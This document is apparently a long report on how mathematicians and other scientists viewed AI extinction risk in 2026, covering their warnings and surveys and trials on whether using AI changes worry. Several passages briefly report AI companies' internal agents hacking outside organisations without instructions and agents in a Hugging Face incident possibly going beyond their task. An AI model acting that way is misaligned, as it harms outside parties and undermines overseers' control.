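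Speed also affects F, because governments need time to write laws and negotiate treaties. According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that something like an international treaty to slow down AI would probably do far more for safety in the short term than better mathematical theory. The fellows' request for an emergency declaration fits this view. If speed makes the danger worse, the most direct remedy is to slow down AI, which doesn't require first solving the problem of an AI system's goals.

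### The warnings that surrounded the letter

The letter's signatories had other reasons to think about extinction that month. On September 8, the day OpenAI announced the Navier-Stokes result, Jacob Coxon published a post about his resignation from Anthropic. He accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios.

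Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. He put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Many people thought this was either a blunder or a calculated attempt to make Anthropic's technology sound powerful shortly before its shares went on sale. Green wanted mathematicians to answer this suspicion.

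*U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that summer that their internal AI agents hacked outside organisations without explicit instructions. In the last week of July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter asking for American infrastructure that could pause or slow AI development. Tsimerman said he was happy to see the letter.

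| Date in 2026 | Event | Mainly evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| July | AI companies disclose hacks by their own agents | Aims and control |
| July 28 | AI company employees ask for ways to slow or pause AI | What insiders believe |
| September 8 | OpenAI announces the Navier-Stokes result | Capability |
| September 8 | Coxon publishes his warning | What insiders believe |
| September 9 | Christiano joins OpenAI's board and warns that "most people could die" | What insiders believe |
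| September 11 | 25 Fields medallists protest about harm to mathematics | What mathematicians value |
| September 16 | Fellows of the Royal Society write to Nurse | What mathematicians believe |

The order of events suggests that impressive proofs alone were not enough to make mathematicians warn of danger to humanity. The summer's results made them worry mostly about their own field, and a large group of them warned about humanity only after the insiders' warnings had spread. But the Navier-Stokes result came out on the same day as Coxon's post, so it's unclear from the dates which of the two did more to prompt the letter. Finding out would require interviewing the signatories, and even they might not be sure.

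In *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, Gary Marcus (2026) compared Coxon's post with several that Tao had just written about the harm AI was doing to mathematics. He found Tao's posts more compelling. He thought Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon and said too little about current harms.

The warnings continued after the letter. On October 3, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that there is about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. Gowers published a post on extinction less than two weeks later.

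### Timothy Gowers thinks again

By 2026, Gowers had about as much contact with frontier models as any mathematician outside the AI companies. OpenAI gave him early access to some of them, and he was one of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance result. If exposure to capable models were enough to make someone take the risk of extinction seriously, he should have come to do so.

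Gowers had also heard the argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people best known for making it. They recorded a three-hour conversation about AI risk in January 2025, after Yudkowsky had been looking for a well-known scientist to press him on it. The recording was never released. Gowers thinks this was probably because he took the risk much less seriously than Yudkowsky did and offered only elementary objections, though he also had some trouble with his sound.

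His main objection then was that AI might not have wants at all. In his post he sorts such arguments into layers. The bottom layer is the arguments that occur to people when they first think about an issue, the next is the usual replies, then come replies to those, and so on. He admits that until recently his own arguments about extinction came from the bottom layer, and compares them to climate deniers' claims, whose refutations anyone could find within seconds.

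The argument about whether AI systems want anything is an example of these layers. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in their book that an AI system doesn't need feelings to be dangerous. A chess program feels no desire, but it defends its queen and blocks its opponent's plans as a player who wanted to win would. A sceptic can answer that a chess program's aims are limited to the game, and that a chatbot's end when it has finished its task. The Hugging Face incident weakens that answer, though observers disagreed about whether OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their task. The disagreement at this level is about how far a system will go to complete a task and whether people can set limits that hold, rather than whether machines have desires.

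None of this requires an opinion about how good AI is at mathematics. Between January 2025 and September 2026, models went from unreliable assistants to solvers of famous problems, and Gowers saw much of this progress up close. He says his arguments about extinction stayed in the bottom layer for most of that time. The probability chain predicts roughly this for someone whose doubts are about M, because better proofs would not change those doubts.

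He accepted Tsimerman's invitation to join MAISI's scientific advisory panel, which prompted him to think harder about extinction. He began a post about Critch and Tsimerman's paper, became busy, and had to start again because extinction had "suddenly" become a hot topic. When he began the first version, he didn't know about some of the more disturbing aspects of the Hugging Face incident because he had been too lazy to read about it in detail. He got his copy of Soares and Yudkowsky's book from Jessica Wang, another mathematician who had turned to AI safety. He found it better than he had expected, and the finished post is largely a reaction to it.

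Two of the four causes reached Gowers through other mathematicians, and the other two were things he read. In the experiments on nanotechnology, people tended to side with experts who seemed to share their values, and a fellow Fields medallist and a colleague at dinner are close to ideal messengers for Gowers. Except for the incident, they told him nothing he couldn't have found out in January 2025. AI's growing abilities may still have mattered indirectly, since Tsimerman might not have started an institute, or found mathematicians willing to join it, if the models hadn't improved.

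Gowers says he had not looked sooner because part of him actively resisted thinking about extinction, fearing it would force him to face moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He asks whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for the same reason, after someone told him that nobody could read it and not become a vegetarian.

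A scientist can work with a model every day and still avoid everything written about where AI might lead. This kind of calm comes from avoiding the subject, rather than from hundreds of uneventful sessions or from seeing a model make mistakes. Research on older technologies did not predict it, and more use would not necessarily end it. If many scientists avoid the subject, surveys may find heavy users who are unworried about extinction simply because they have never examined the arguments.

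Gowers does offer one argument that doesn't depend on being very worried. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, since more than eight billion people are alive:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption is stronger for someone who thinks the risk is small. Mathematicians would have to remove one part in 300 of the risk if the total is 30%, but a tenth of it if the total is 1%, which is a lot to expect of a new institute. Gowers is too uncertain himself to argue for a particular level of concern. He hopes that people who dismiss the risk for bottom-layer reasons will at least notice that those reasons have answers.

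### Mathematicians who are not alarmed

The Royal Society responded to the letter by holding a conference, Mathematics in the Age of AI, on October 29. About 300 people attended at its London headquarters, and 700 more took part online. The signatories had asked for a declaration of emergency, and Luckhurst doubts that they had a conference in mind. Green and his Oxford colleague Jon Keating, who convened the conference, were looking for a "constructive path" forward. The mood was serious but not uniformly gloomy, and participants also held technical discussions of recent work in number theory.

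Many mathematicians who say they are worried are still describing an outcome that would be terrible for mathematics but that everyone could survive. In early August, OpenAI invited leading mathematicians to its San Francisco offices to discuss what people would do if AI overtook them. Daniel Litt told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that high-quality mathematical research might disappear and that human expertise in mathematics could be "totally lost".

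Litt, Gowers and Tsimerman all studied the same unit distance proof in May. Over the following months, Tsimerman left mathematics to work on extinction risk, Gowers put off thinking about extinction until someone asked him to, and Litt warned about the loss of expertise. Litt may be worried about extinction too, and three people are a small sample. But since they saw the same evidence of capability, their different responses must come mostly from what they already believed and cared about.

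One mathematician told Coda Story that Claude had solved a problem within 30 minutes. The mathematician was relieved, because the result ended work on a dead end, but also "disconcerted" by what Claude could do in so little time.

Some of the most reassuring remarks by mathematicians are not about catastrophe. Ravi Vakil said on Quanta Magazine's podcast *The Joy of Why* that he was "absolutely not alarmed", but he was talking about models getting better scores on a test. The common argument that mathematicians will always find new work doesn't address the risk of catastrophe either. According to Understanding AI, one version comes from a 2014 book by Jordan Ellenberg, who compared mathematicians to action heroes outrunning a fireball, always just ahead of what computers can do. Ellenberg made an exception for machines that completely surpass human mental powers and end civilisation. His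 argument assumes that there is no catastrophe, so it can't be a reason to think that there won't be one.

A sceptic about C could argue, more relevantly, that models might never produce fundamentally new ideas. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI told Understanding AI in the summer that models might hit this limit or might get past it with more training, and that the evidence so far fitted either possibility. That position was reasonable in early August but is harder to defend after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, although a model could conceivably prove famous conjectures and still be poor at inventing theories or running a laboratory.

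In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an academic who runs an online research group reports that in 2025, colleagues responded to explanations of Soares and Yudkowsky's argument with incredulous stares. In 2026 they still stared, but they also asked what they should do. The doom they feel is mostly about losing their jobs, and some have begun to doubt that their life's work matters.

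## Surveys of researchers, 2023 to 2026

The mathematicians who warned of extinction in 2026 are a small and unusual group. Surveys cover many more scientists, including those who use a chatbot only to edit their English and wouldn't write an essay about AI. Between 2023 and 2026, publishers, journals, universities and AI companies asked thousands of researchers whether they used AI and what worried them about it.

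Testing whether use affects worry requires comparing the share of users who worry with the share of non-users who worry. The organisers of the large surveys mostly published separate totals for use and worry. They also asked mainly about errors, ethics and jobs, and hardly at all about weapons or loss of control.

### Use and worry rise together

Nature surveyed more than 1,600 researchers around the world in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. More than half expected AI tools to be "very important" or "essential" to their fields within a decade, according to a summary by Library Learning Space (2023). Nature later described the respondents' concerns as the spread of misinformation, bias and rising unemployment. Sumability's *AI Writing Tools Gain Traction in Science* reports that 30% had used generative AI to help write papers and 15% to help write grant applications. Many of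 those who expressed concerns may therefore have had little experience with the tools.

In 2024, the academic publisher Elsevier surveyed more than 2,200 researchers, of whom 31% had used ChatGPT for work. Times Higher Education's *One in three researchers now using ChatGPT at work* (2024) reports that 41% felt positive about AI, 48% had mixed feelings, 10% were unsure and 1% felt negative.

Another publisher, Wiley, surveyed researchers in two consecutive years about their use of AI and their concerns about it. The 2024 survey covered almost 5,000 researchers from more than 70 countries. The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI, but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds* reports that 45% of the first 1,043 respondents used AI in their research, mainly to translate, proofread and edit. When asked what held them back, 54% of researchers cited ethical concerns, 51% errors and invented facts,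 and 47% data protection.

In August 2025, Wiley surveyed another 2,430 researchers, according to its press release, *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers*. The table combines figures from Research Information's *Researchers' AI expectations undergo "significant reality check"*, Futurism, and Broken House Company's *Researchers' trust in AI declines despite increased adoption* (2026).

| Wiley's measure | 2024 | 2025 |
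|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools at all | 57% | 84% |
| Use AI for research and publication | 45% | 62% |
| Worry about invented facts | 51% | 64% |
| Believe AI surpasses humans in most uses | Over 50% | Under 33% |

The rise in worry is too large to be sampling error, which would usually shift a figure from 1,043 people by no more than about three percentage points. The lower expectations in the last row are more surprising, because the models had become much better in the meantime. Research Information attributes them to first-hand experience, which is plausible, since people who start using a model soon find its common faults. Most of the 2025 respondents (85%) also said that AI had made them more efficient.

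But Wiley's totals can't show that users became worried. If it had surveyed the same 100 researchers both times, the totals could mean that 17 of them started using AI for research between the surveys and 13 started worrying about invented facts. The totals would be the same whether all 13 were new users who had caught a model inventing a reference, or all 13 were among the 38 who still didn't use AI for research, and had read about invented references in the news.

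Surveys from different years are hard to compare because the people who answer may change. For example, researchers who agreed to a survey about AI in 2025 may have been more sceptical than those who agreed in 2024.

Not every repeated poll found such a clear shift. SciPinion's *Scientists' evolving views on AI one year later* reports that the share of scientists with strong concerns rose from 5.4% to 8.7%, while the share who were very optimistic fell from 26.9% to 22.2%. SciPinion thought this might be growing polarisation, but some of the enthusiasm had just become milder. The "somewhat optimistic" group grew from 41.4% to 47.6%, so the total share of optimists rose slightly, from 68.3% to 69.8%.

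### What counts as using AI

Estimates of how many researchers use AI vary widely even within one year. Elsevier's estimate for 2024 was 31%. Wiley's were 45% and 57% for 2024 and 62% and 84% for 2025, depending on the question. Another survey, cited in a 2026 article in Issues in Science and Technology, found that use rose from 37% in 2024 to 58% in 2025.

Some survey questions about AI use are broad. In *The current AI landscape*, Elsevier asked whether people had used an AI product or "an AI feature on a product you use regularly", which could include a lot of ordinary software. Some users may also not report their use. In a 2025 Nature poll of 5,000 researchers, those who had used AI to prepare a manuscript often said they hadn't disclosed it, according to Library Learning Space (2025).

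Far fewer researchers have hands-on experience with a frontier model than any of these figures suggest. A chemist who has a chatbot correct her grammar counts as a user, as does a mathematician who works on lemmas with a reasoning model every morning, but the chemist has learned much less about what AI can do in research. If only the mathematician's kind of use changes people's minds, a survey that groups them together will understate the change.

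### Worried researchers who use AI anyway

In June 2026, Nature published a poll of 1,907 researchers from 75 countries, 38% of them in the United States. It asked how they felt about AI, how it was affecting science and how often they used it. Of the respondents, 48% felt negative about AI, 30% positive and 22% neutral. A quarter used AI tools for research every day, 26% weekly and 15% monthly, while 34% never did.

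When Nature asked about using tools such as language models to analyse data and literature, 63% of respondents thought that the risks outweighed the benefits. The article does not separate users of AI from non-users in this figure. But only 34% of respondents never used AI, so at least 29% of respondents, or about 44% of users, must have been users who took this view. The true share is probably higher, since it is unlikely that every non-user took this view.

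So a lot of researchers were using AI in mid-2026 while thinking that one of its main uses in science did more harm than good. Pressure from competitors helps to explain this, as nearly 60% thought they would be left behind if they didn't use AI. Alexander Gibson, a PhD candidate in Brisbane, told Nature that he had used a language model to extract data from articles. The model made mistakes, but his project was feasible only with its help, as extracting the data by hand would have been very hard.

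An earlier survey at MIT, run by the student newspaper The Tech (2025) in November 2025, had similar results. It included 248 graduate students and postdocs. About 46% used language models every day and another 35% a few times a week. Around 60% were "very concerned" about relying on the models too much, and over half were very concerned about inaccurate output. If 81% were frequent users and 60% were very concerned about overreliance, at least 41% were both. The respondents included a disproportionate number of mechanical and aerospace engineers and too few mathematicians and computer scientists to be representative.

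In Elsevier's poll, 1% of researchers felt negative about AI, compared with 48% in Nature's poll two years later. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Elsevier let people say they had mixed feelings, which was the most popular answer, while Nature reported only positive, negative and neutral. Some researchers probably did turn against AI, but the share who felt positive changed much less, falling from 41% to 30%.

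The two organisations also recruited their respondents differently. Nature advertised its poll on its website, on social media and in a newsletter, so people with strong opinions had more reason to take part. A University of Chicago group encountered strong opinions when it invited scientists to judge AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that the group reworded the invitation after some scientists sent "inappropriate messages" and others sent praise and offers to collaborate.

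Three months after Nature's poll, Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Its results were much more positive than the poll's. Nearly half of the scientists used some form of AI every day, almost twice the share in Nature's poll, and on average they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. The problems they reported were mostly practical. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk, and they spent a lot of time checking AI output. They also reported a shift towards less ambitious questions.

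Both polls could be accurate for the people who answered. The questions were different, and someone can save seven hours a week by using AI and still think it is bad for science. But the polls were taken in the same year and differ widely on something as simple as daily use, which is a reason not to treat either as representative of scientists in general.

### Who asked about weapons or loss of control

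| Survey | Respondents | Worries covered in the main results | Misuse or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature, 2023 | 1,600+ | Misinformation, bias, unemployment | Misinformation only |
| Wiley, 2024 | Almost 5,000 | Errors, ethics, privacy, lack of transparency | No separate figure |
| Wiley, 2025 | 2,430 | Errors, privacy, security | No separate figure |
| The Tech, 2025 | 248 graduate students and postdocs | Overreliance, errors, effects on society | No separate figure |
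| Nature, 2026 | 1,907 | Harm to science, being left behind | No separate figure |
| Codreanu and colleagues, 2026 | 637 | Backlogs, checking, less ambitious questions | No separate figure |

None of these results shows how many scientists think AI might help someone make a weapon or might escape human control. Wiley's category of ethical concerns is broad enough to include such fears, but the survey doesn't show how many of the 54% had them in mind. The students and postdocs at MIT rated the effects of language models on six areas, including democracy, health care and education, but not physical safety.

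Even an open-ended question can be worded in a way that steers respondents away from mentioning catastrophic risks. Wagman, Dearing and Chetty (2025), in *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization*, surveyed 66 employees of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States and interviewed 22 of them. They asked people to describe any ethical concerns about using language models "in your work". The answers were about unreliable output, overreliance, confidential data, publishing and jobs. A respondent who worried about extinction might reasonably have left that out, since it has little to do with using a chatbot at the laboratory.

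Biomedical researchers are closer to misuse risk than most scientists. But Ithaka S+R's *Adoption of generative AI by academic biomedical researchers* lists poor output, social and environmental harm, and threats to research ethics, but not weapons, among the common criticisms of generative AI in research.

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026) came closest to asking about wider dangers. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, who are PhD students and postdocs at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from almost 60 institutions between September 17 and October 8, 2026. They asked which of many possible concerns worried respondents significantly. The three concerns that respondents agreed on most, whether they felt good or bad about AI in mathematics, were "broader implications beyond math", the strain on reviewers and unequal access to computing power.

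"Broader implications" could mean anything from energy use to human extinction, so this result doesn't measure concern about loss-of-control risk. Another question, about the ethics of using AI, gave misinformation and military contracts as examples. One respondent said they had never thought about such things before reading that question, so survey questions can prompt concerns that respondents didn't already have.

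The best comparison comes from people who work on AI itself. In O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a team led from University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% named an existential risk. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, breaks down 3,718 of the answers. Malicious use came to 10.6%, misinformation to 8.8%, and alignment and control to 4.0%. (A separate category called "misuse", at 9.9%, meant using AI wrongly or inappropriately, so it was mostly not misuse risk in the sense used here.)

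Existential risk and control together make up at most 7.4% of answers, and may make up slightly less because some answers seem to have received more than one label. But a person's greatest worry is a poor measure of how dangerous they think something is. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still name misinformation, which is already happening and seems almost certain to continue. The team had also finished the study by March 2026, before AI solved any famous mathematical problems that year.

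AI researchers can look far more alarmed when they are asked a different question. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two results are compatible, since people can want a slowdown because of jobs or misinformation, or because of a danger that worries them a lot but isn't their greatest worry. A figure of 3% would have been just as easy to misread if the London team had put its question to outside scientists.

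### How enthusiasts make AI look calming

Even if a survey reported worry separately for users and non-users, a gap between them might have nothing to do with using AI. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 scientists, half are enthusiastic about new technology, and of these 80% use AI and 20% worry about it. Of the other half, 30% use AI and 60% worry. Using AI changes nobody's mind, so users and non-users within each half worry at the same rate. Across the whole group, however, 31% of users worry, compared with 51% of non-users.

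| | Users | Worried users | Non-users | Worried non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 enthusiasts | 400 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| 500 others | 150 | 90 | 350 | 210 |
| Total | 550 | 170 | 450 | 230 |

Of the 550 scientists who use AI, 170 (31%) worry about AI risk, compared with 230 of the 450 who don't use it (51%). The whole gap is a selection effect, because the people who chose to use AI were less worried before they started. If a newspaper reported the gap, many readers would wrongly conclude that trying AI had reassured the users.

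A pollster could detect this by comparing enthusiasts who use AI with enthusiasts who don't, since 20% of each group worries. That works only if the pollster measured enthusiasm before anyone tried AI. If using AI makes people enthusiastic, comparing people who are now equally enthusiastic would hide part of the effect of using it.

Selection can also hide an effect in the opposite direction. Suppose using AI raises the share of worried users in each half by ten percentage points. Then 120 of the 400 enthusiastic users worry, and 105 of the other 150. That is 225 of 550 users, or 41%, still well below the 51% of non-users. Using AI would therefore appear to reduce worry even though it increased it.

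A final version of the example applies to surveys that compare users from one year to the next. In this version, using AI still changes nobody's mind, but competition for jobs pushes more people into using it. A year later, 90% of the enthusiasts and 60% of the others use it. Now 270 of the 750 users (36%) and 130 of the 250 non-users (52%) are worried. Both percentages have risen, although the same 400 people are worried as before. They rose because the newcomers were more worried than existing users and slightly less worried than those who remained non-users.

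Some scientists may well be taking up AI reluctantly. One of the young mathematicians would "strongly prefer to never use AI in math" but felt pressure to keep up with colleagues who did. If many reluctant scientists take up AI, surveys will find a growing number of worried users, even if using the models has not made anyone more worried.

There is good evidence that worry keeps some scientists from using AI. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) sorts the ethical reasons that some scientists who program gave for avoiding AI tools. The environment came up 25 times, the conduct of AI companies 24 times and general mistrust 13 times. These worries explain why they don't use AI, so their worry shouldn't be attributed to inexperience with it. Research on the general public, such as *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), likewise treats worry as a possible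 predictor of who uses AI.

For OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. They reported that 98% of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The 250 respondents answered a hypothetical question about a discovery that would take ten years without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). In Nature's June 2026 poll, only 23% of researchers thought AI was having a positive impact on research. The two surveys asked different questions, but scientists who expected nothing from ChatGPT were also unlikely to sign up for OpenAI's plan.

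People also stop using AI, which can make survey results misleading. One mathematician in Brandenberger and colleagues' survey gave a model a lemma to prove, got a faulty proof and called the experiment "a complete and utter waste of time and money". If that mathematician stops using AI, the next survey may count them as a non-user, and their low opinion will look like the prejudice of someone who never tried it. Pollsters could avoid this by asking non-users whether they had used AI before and why they stopped.

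Surveys could also ask scientists about an unrelated risk, such as nuclear power. In nanotechnology research, people who knew about nanotechnology were also less afraid of mad cow disease. If scientists who use AI were unusually calm about nuclear power too, their calm about AI would probably come more from temperament than from using chatbots.

### What the surveys support for each kind of risk

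These surveys are most informative about the risk of errors in research. At least 44% of the AI users in Nature's poll thought the risks of analysing data and literature with such tools outweighed the benefits, so using AI doesn't eliminate this worry. It probably causes some of it, because users can see errors for themselves. Gibson, for example, complained about mistakes in his own data. But no survey here followed the same people before and after they started using AI, so nobody can say how much of the increase in Wiley's figures came from experience.

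Young mathematicians also connect their fears for their discipline with their own use of AI. In Brandenberger and colleagues' survey, 69.9% said that over the past couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports from the survey's charts that 77% felt less motivated to do research, while 55% disliked using AI for it and 31% liked it. One respondent spent two weeks on a proof that turned out to be wrong, and AI immediately found a much shorter one. The respondent now thinks coming up with technical proofs is meaningless. Another gets more done with AI but expects it to overtake mathematicians within a year or so, even at choosing problems, and has become "much more pessimistic about the future".

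These comments are better evidence than the percentages, because the respondents say what changed their minds. But Brandenberger and colleagues ran the survey just after the Navier-Stokes announcement and the Fields medallists' protest. They distributed it through colleagues and mailing lists, and they warn against treating it as rigorous data collection. Public events and private sessions probably both contributed to the pessimism, and the survey can't separate their effects.

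The surveys provide almost no evidence on misuse risk in either direction. The forecasting studies of biosecurity experts involved far fewer people but are much more useful, because the researchers asked directly about deaths from an epidemic.

About half a dozen of the comments that Brandenberger and colleagues published mention extinction or existential risk. One compares worrying about mathematicians' careers to a dinosaur worrying that a meteor's shadow will spoil its trip to the beach. Another says that "a large fraction of informed and thoughtful people" seem to expect everyone to die within a few years, and a third refers to scenarios in the media. Where these comments explain the fear, they cite what other people believe, and none mentions anything that a model did while the respondent was using it. The question didn't ask for such details, and only about half of the comments were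 published. Still, mathematicians answering the same survey did describe their own sessions when they explained their fears for mathematics.

One survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), did relate people's use of AI to a belief about danger, but its expert respondents were AI researchers, and the belief concerned possible future systems with feelings or other experiences of their own. The survey also covered members of the public, and its analysis controlled for age, gender, religiosity and politics. In the public sample, heavier users of generative AI were less likely to think that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without experiences. Among AI researchers, use had no significant link to this belief. Researchers who used AI more differed only in being more likely to want developers to try to build such systems.

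## Trials and public surveys: does use itself change opinion?

A randomised trial avoids the selection effects that complicate surveys of researchers. If access to a chatbot is assigned at random, a clear difference in opinion between the groups afterwards is probably due to the chatbot. But most people in the relevant trials and polls were not scientists.

### Professionals who got ChatGPT at random

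The most direct evidence comes from ChatGPT's first months. In January and February 2023, Noy and Zhang ran an online experiment with 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Each participant did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email, and could earn a bonus for high-quality work.

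Between the two tasks, a random half of the participants signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and learned how to use it. The other half signed up for Overleaf, a document editor, so that both groups put in the same effort. On the second task, 80% of the ChatGPT group used the chatbot. Access to it cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%.

Participants then answered three questions about AI on scales from 1 to 10.

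| Question | Effect of access to ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| How worried are you about AI replacing workers in your occupation? | +0.27 standard deviations |
| How optimistic are you that AI may make those workers more productive? | +0.38 |
| How optimistic are you about the impacts of future advances in AI? | +0.21 |

The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. A rise of 0.27 would take someone with average worry to about the 61st percentile.

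So a single session made people both more worried about their jobs and more excited about AI. If Noy and Zhang had asked only the third question, they would have found a small rise in optimism and missed the worry. They didn't ask about weapons, loss of control or extinction.

These figures probably understate the effect of using ChatGPT, because some people in the ChatGPT group didn't use it and 10–20% of the other group did. Access raised use by only 60 to 70 percentage points. If access affected worry only through use, using ChatGPT raised worry by about 0.27 ÷ 0.65, or 0.4 standard deviations. But this is a strong assumption, because a lesson on ChatGPT might make people think about their jobs even if they never used it.

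### Why the differences disappeared

Two weeks later, the two groups no longer differed in worry, excitement or optimism, and they still didn't after two months. Noy and Zhang think the best explanation is that the original differences were short-lived reactions to first encountering the technology. That partly fits the idea that people dismiss a danger once they are used to it, but getting used to it should not have removed the excitement too. People may have just stopped finding ChatGPT surprising.

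In a note, they suggest another explanation: awareness of ChatGPT was rising quickly all over the world, so the people who had not received it in the experiment may have become familiar with it too. In that case, familiarity would have had a lasting effect on both groups. Telling the two explanations apart would require checking whether worry fell in the group that received ChatGPT or rose in the group that did not.

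The follow-up surveys were also a weaker test of use than the original experiment. After two weeks, 34% of the ChatGPT group had used it in their job in the past week, compared with 18% of the others. This 16-point gap was about a quarter of the gap during the experiment. If worry depended on current use, the expected difference would be only about 0.4 × 0.16, or 0.06 standard deviations. With about 417 respondents, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 0.19 standard deviations. The survey could probably have detected the original effect if it had fully lasted, but not a small effect of continued use.

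### What public surveys found about users

In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in Britain online in December 2025 and found that 93% had used a chatbot. 77% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% felt worried about the potential risks, so at least 47% must have felt both.

People who used chatbots at least weekly were less worried than everyone else, with 0.35 times the odds of being worried after adjusting for age, gender, education and politics. If the two groups were otherwise alike, this would mean that roughly 63% of weekly users and 83% of the others were worried. Weekly users also scored almost 19 points higher on a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms).

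This is a large gap, but it may have existed before anyone used a chatbot. The adjustment did not account for people's general attitude to new technology. Weekly users were also much more likely to trust what chatbots told them about subjects such as health and the law. People who trust the answers have reason to use chatbots often and not worry about them, so trust might explain the gap even if use has no effect.

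The survey had no question about extinction. "Potential risks of AI chatbots" could include anything from bad medical advice to catastrophe, and someone who feared only a future superintelligence might reasonably say that chatbots didn't worry them.

An American survey did ask about superintelligence separately. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes how the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 adults in October 2025 about 16 possible concerns. They were most concerned about misinformation, followed by scams and manipulation, and then the use of AI for authoritarian control. Superintelligence ranked 13th, although the average participant was still more than "somewhat concerned" about it.

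People who said they knew more about AI were not clearly more or less concerned. The correlation between knowledge and average concern was −0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 means a perfect one. With 403 people, the true figure could plausibly be between about −0.16 and 0.04, so a strong relationship is unlikely. But participants rated their own knowledge, only ten called themselves experts, and knowing about AI is different from using it.

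People who worried about one thing tended to worry about the others too. The average correlation between the 16 concerns was 0.48, even though they covered topics as different as plagiarism and armed drones. This suggests that a general attitude to AI explains many of the answers, though some people may just have kept choosing similar numbers.

### What people learn from warnings

The Clearer Thinking survey also contained a small experiment. About half the participants, chosen at random, read only a one-sentence definition of each concern. The others also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence concluded with the possibility that such a system would end all life on Earth.

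Across all 16 concerns, the longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which could easily have been chance. In 2006, reading two balanced paragraphs about nanotechnology also left average opinion almost unchanged. These results may not apply to someone like Timothy Gowers, who read an entire book about extinction after a colleague gave it to him.

| Study | Comparison | Difference in concern | Was extinction a separate question? |
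|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang, 2023 | Random access to ChatGPT | Up 0.27 standard deviations for job replacement, gone in two weeks | No |
| Enock and Margetts, 2025 survey | Weekly users and everyone else | Odds of worry 65% lower among weekly users | No |
| Travis M., 2025 survey | More and less self-rated knowledge | No clear difference | No, but superintelligence was |
| Travis M., 2025 survey | Longer and shorter descriptions | Up 0.14 points out of 4, possibly by chance | No, but superintelligence was |

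In *Safety Nudges* (2026), participants answered questions about their previous month with chatbots, then used chatbots with a tool that warned them about risks during use. In the second period, they thought the chatbots' answers were less often correct, but their overall trust in chatbots did not change. Thirteen participants said their view of how trustworthy chatbots were had stayed the same.

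The study compared two periods, so the warnings may not explain the whole change. Still, it suggests people can become more critical of individual answers without changing their general opinion of AI.

A chatbot can influence people by what it argues as well as by how capable it seems. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes an experiment in which people gave their views on policy proposals and then discussed them with a randomly assigned model. Half of the 12 topics were about how people and chatbots interact. The researchers therefore thought a control group was especially important, because just talking to a chatbot might teach people something about AI. Similarly, if a scientist asks a model whether AI will cause human extinction and becomes more worried, the cause could be the quality of the answer or the argument in it.

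### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Scientists often explain their opinion of AI by saying how much time it saves them. These estimates can be badly wrong, even when experienced people make them about familiar work.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers chose 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For most tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

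Before they started, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had saved them 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

The developers had themselves recorded the times that contradicted their impression. But each developer did a task only once, either with AI or without it, so they couldn't see how long it would have taken the other way. A fair comparison required averaging over many tasks, and a developer who had just watched AI write a page of code in seconds might easily have forgotten the time spent correcting it.

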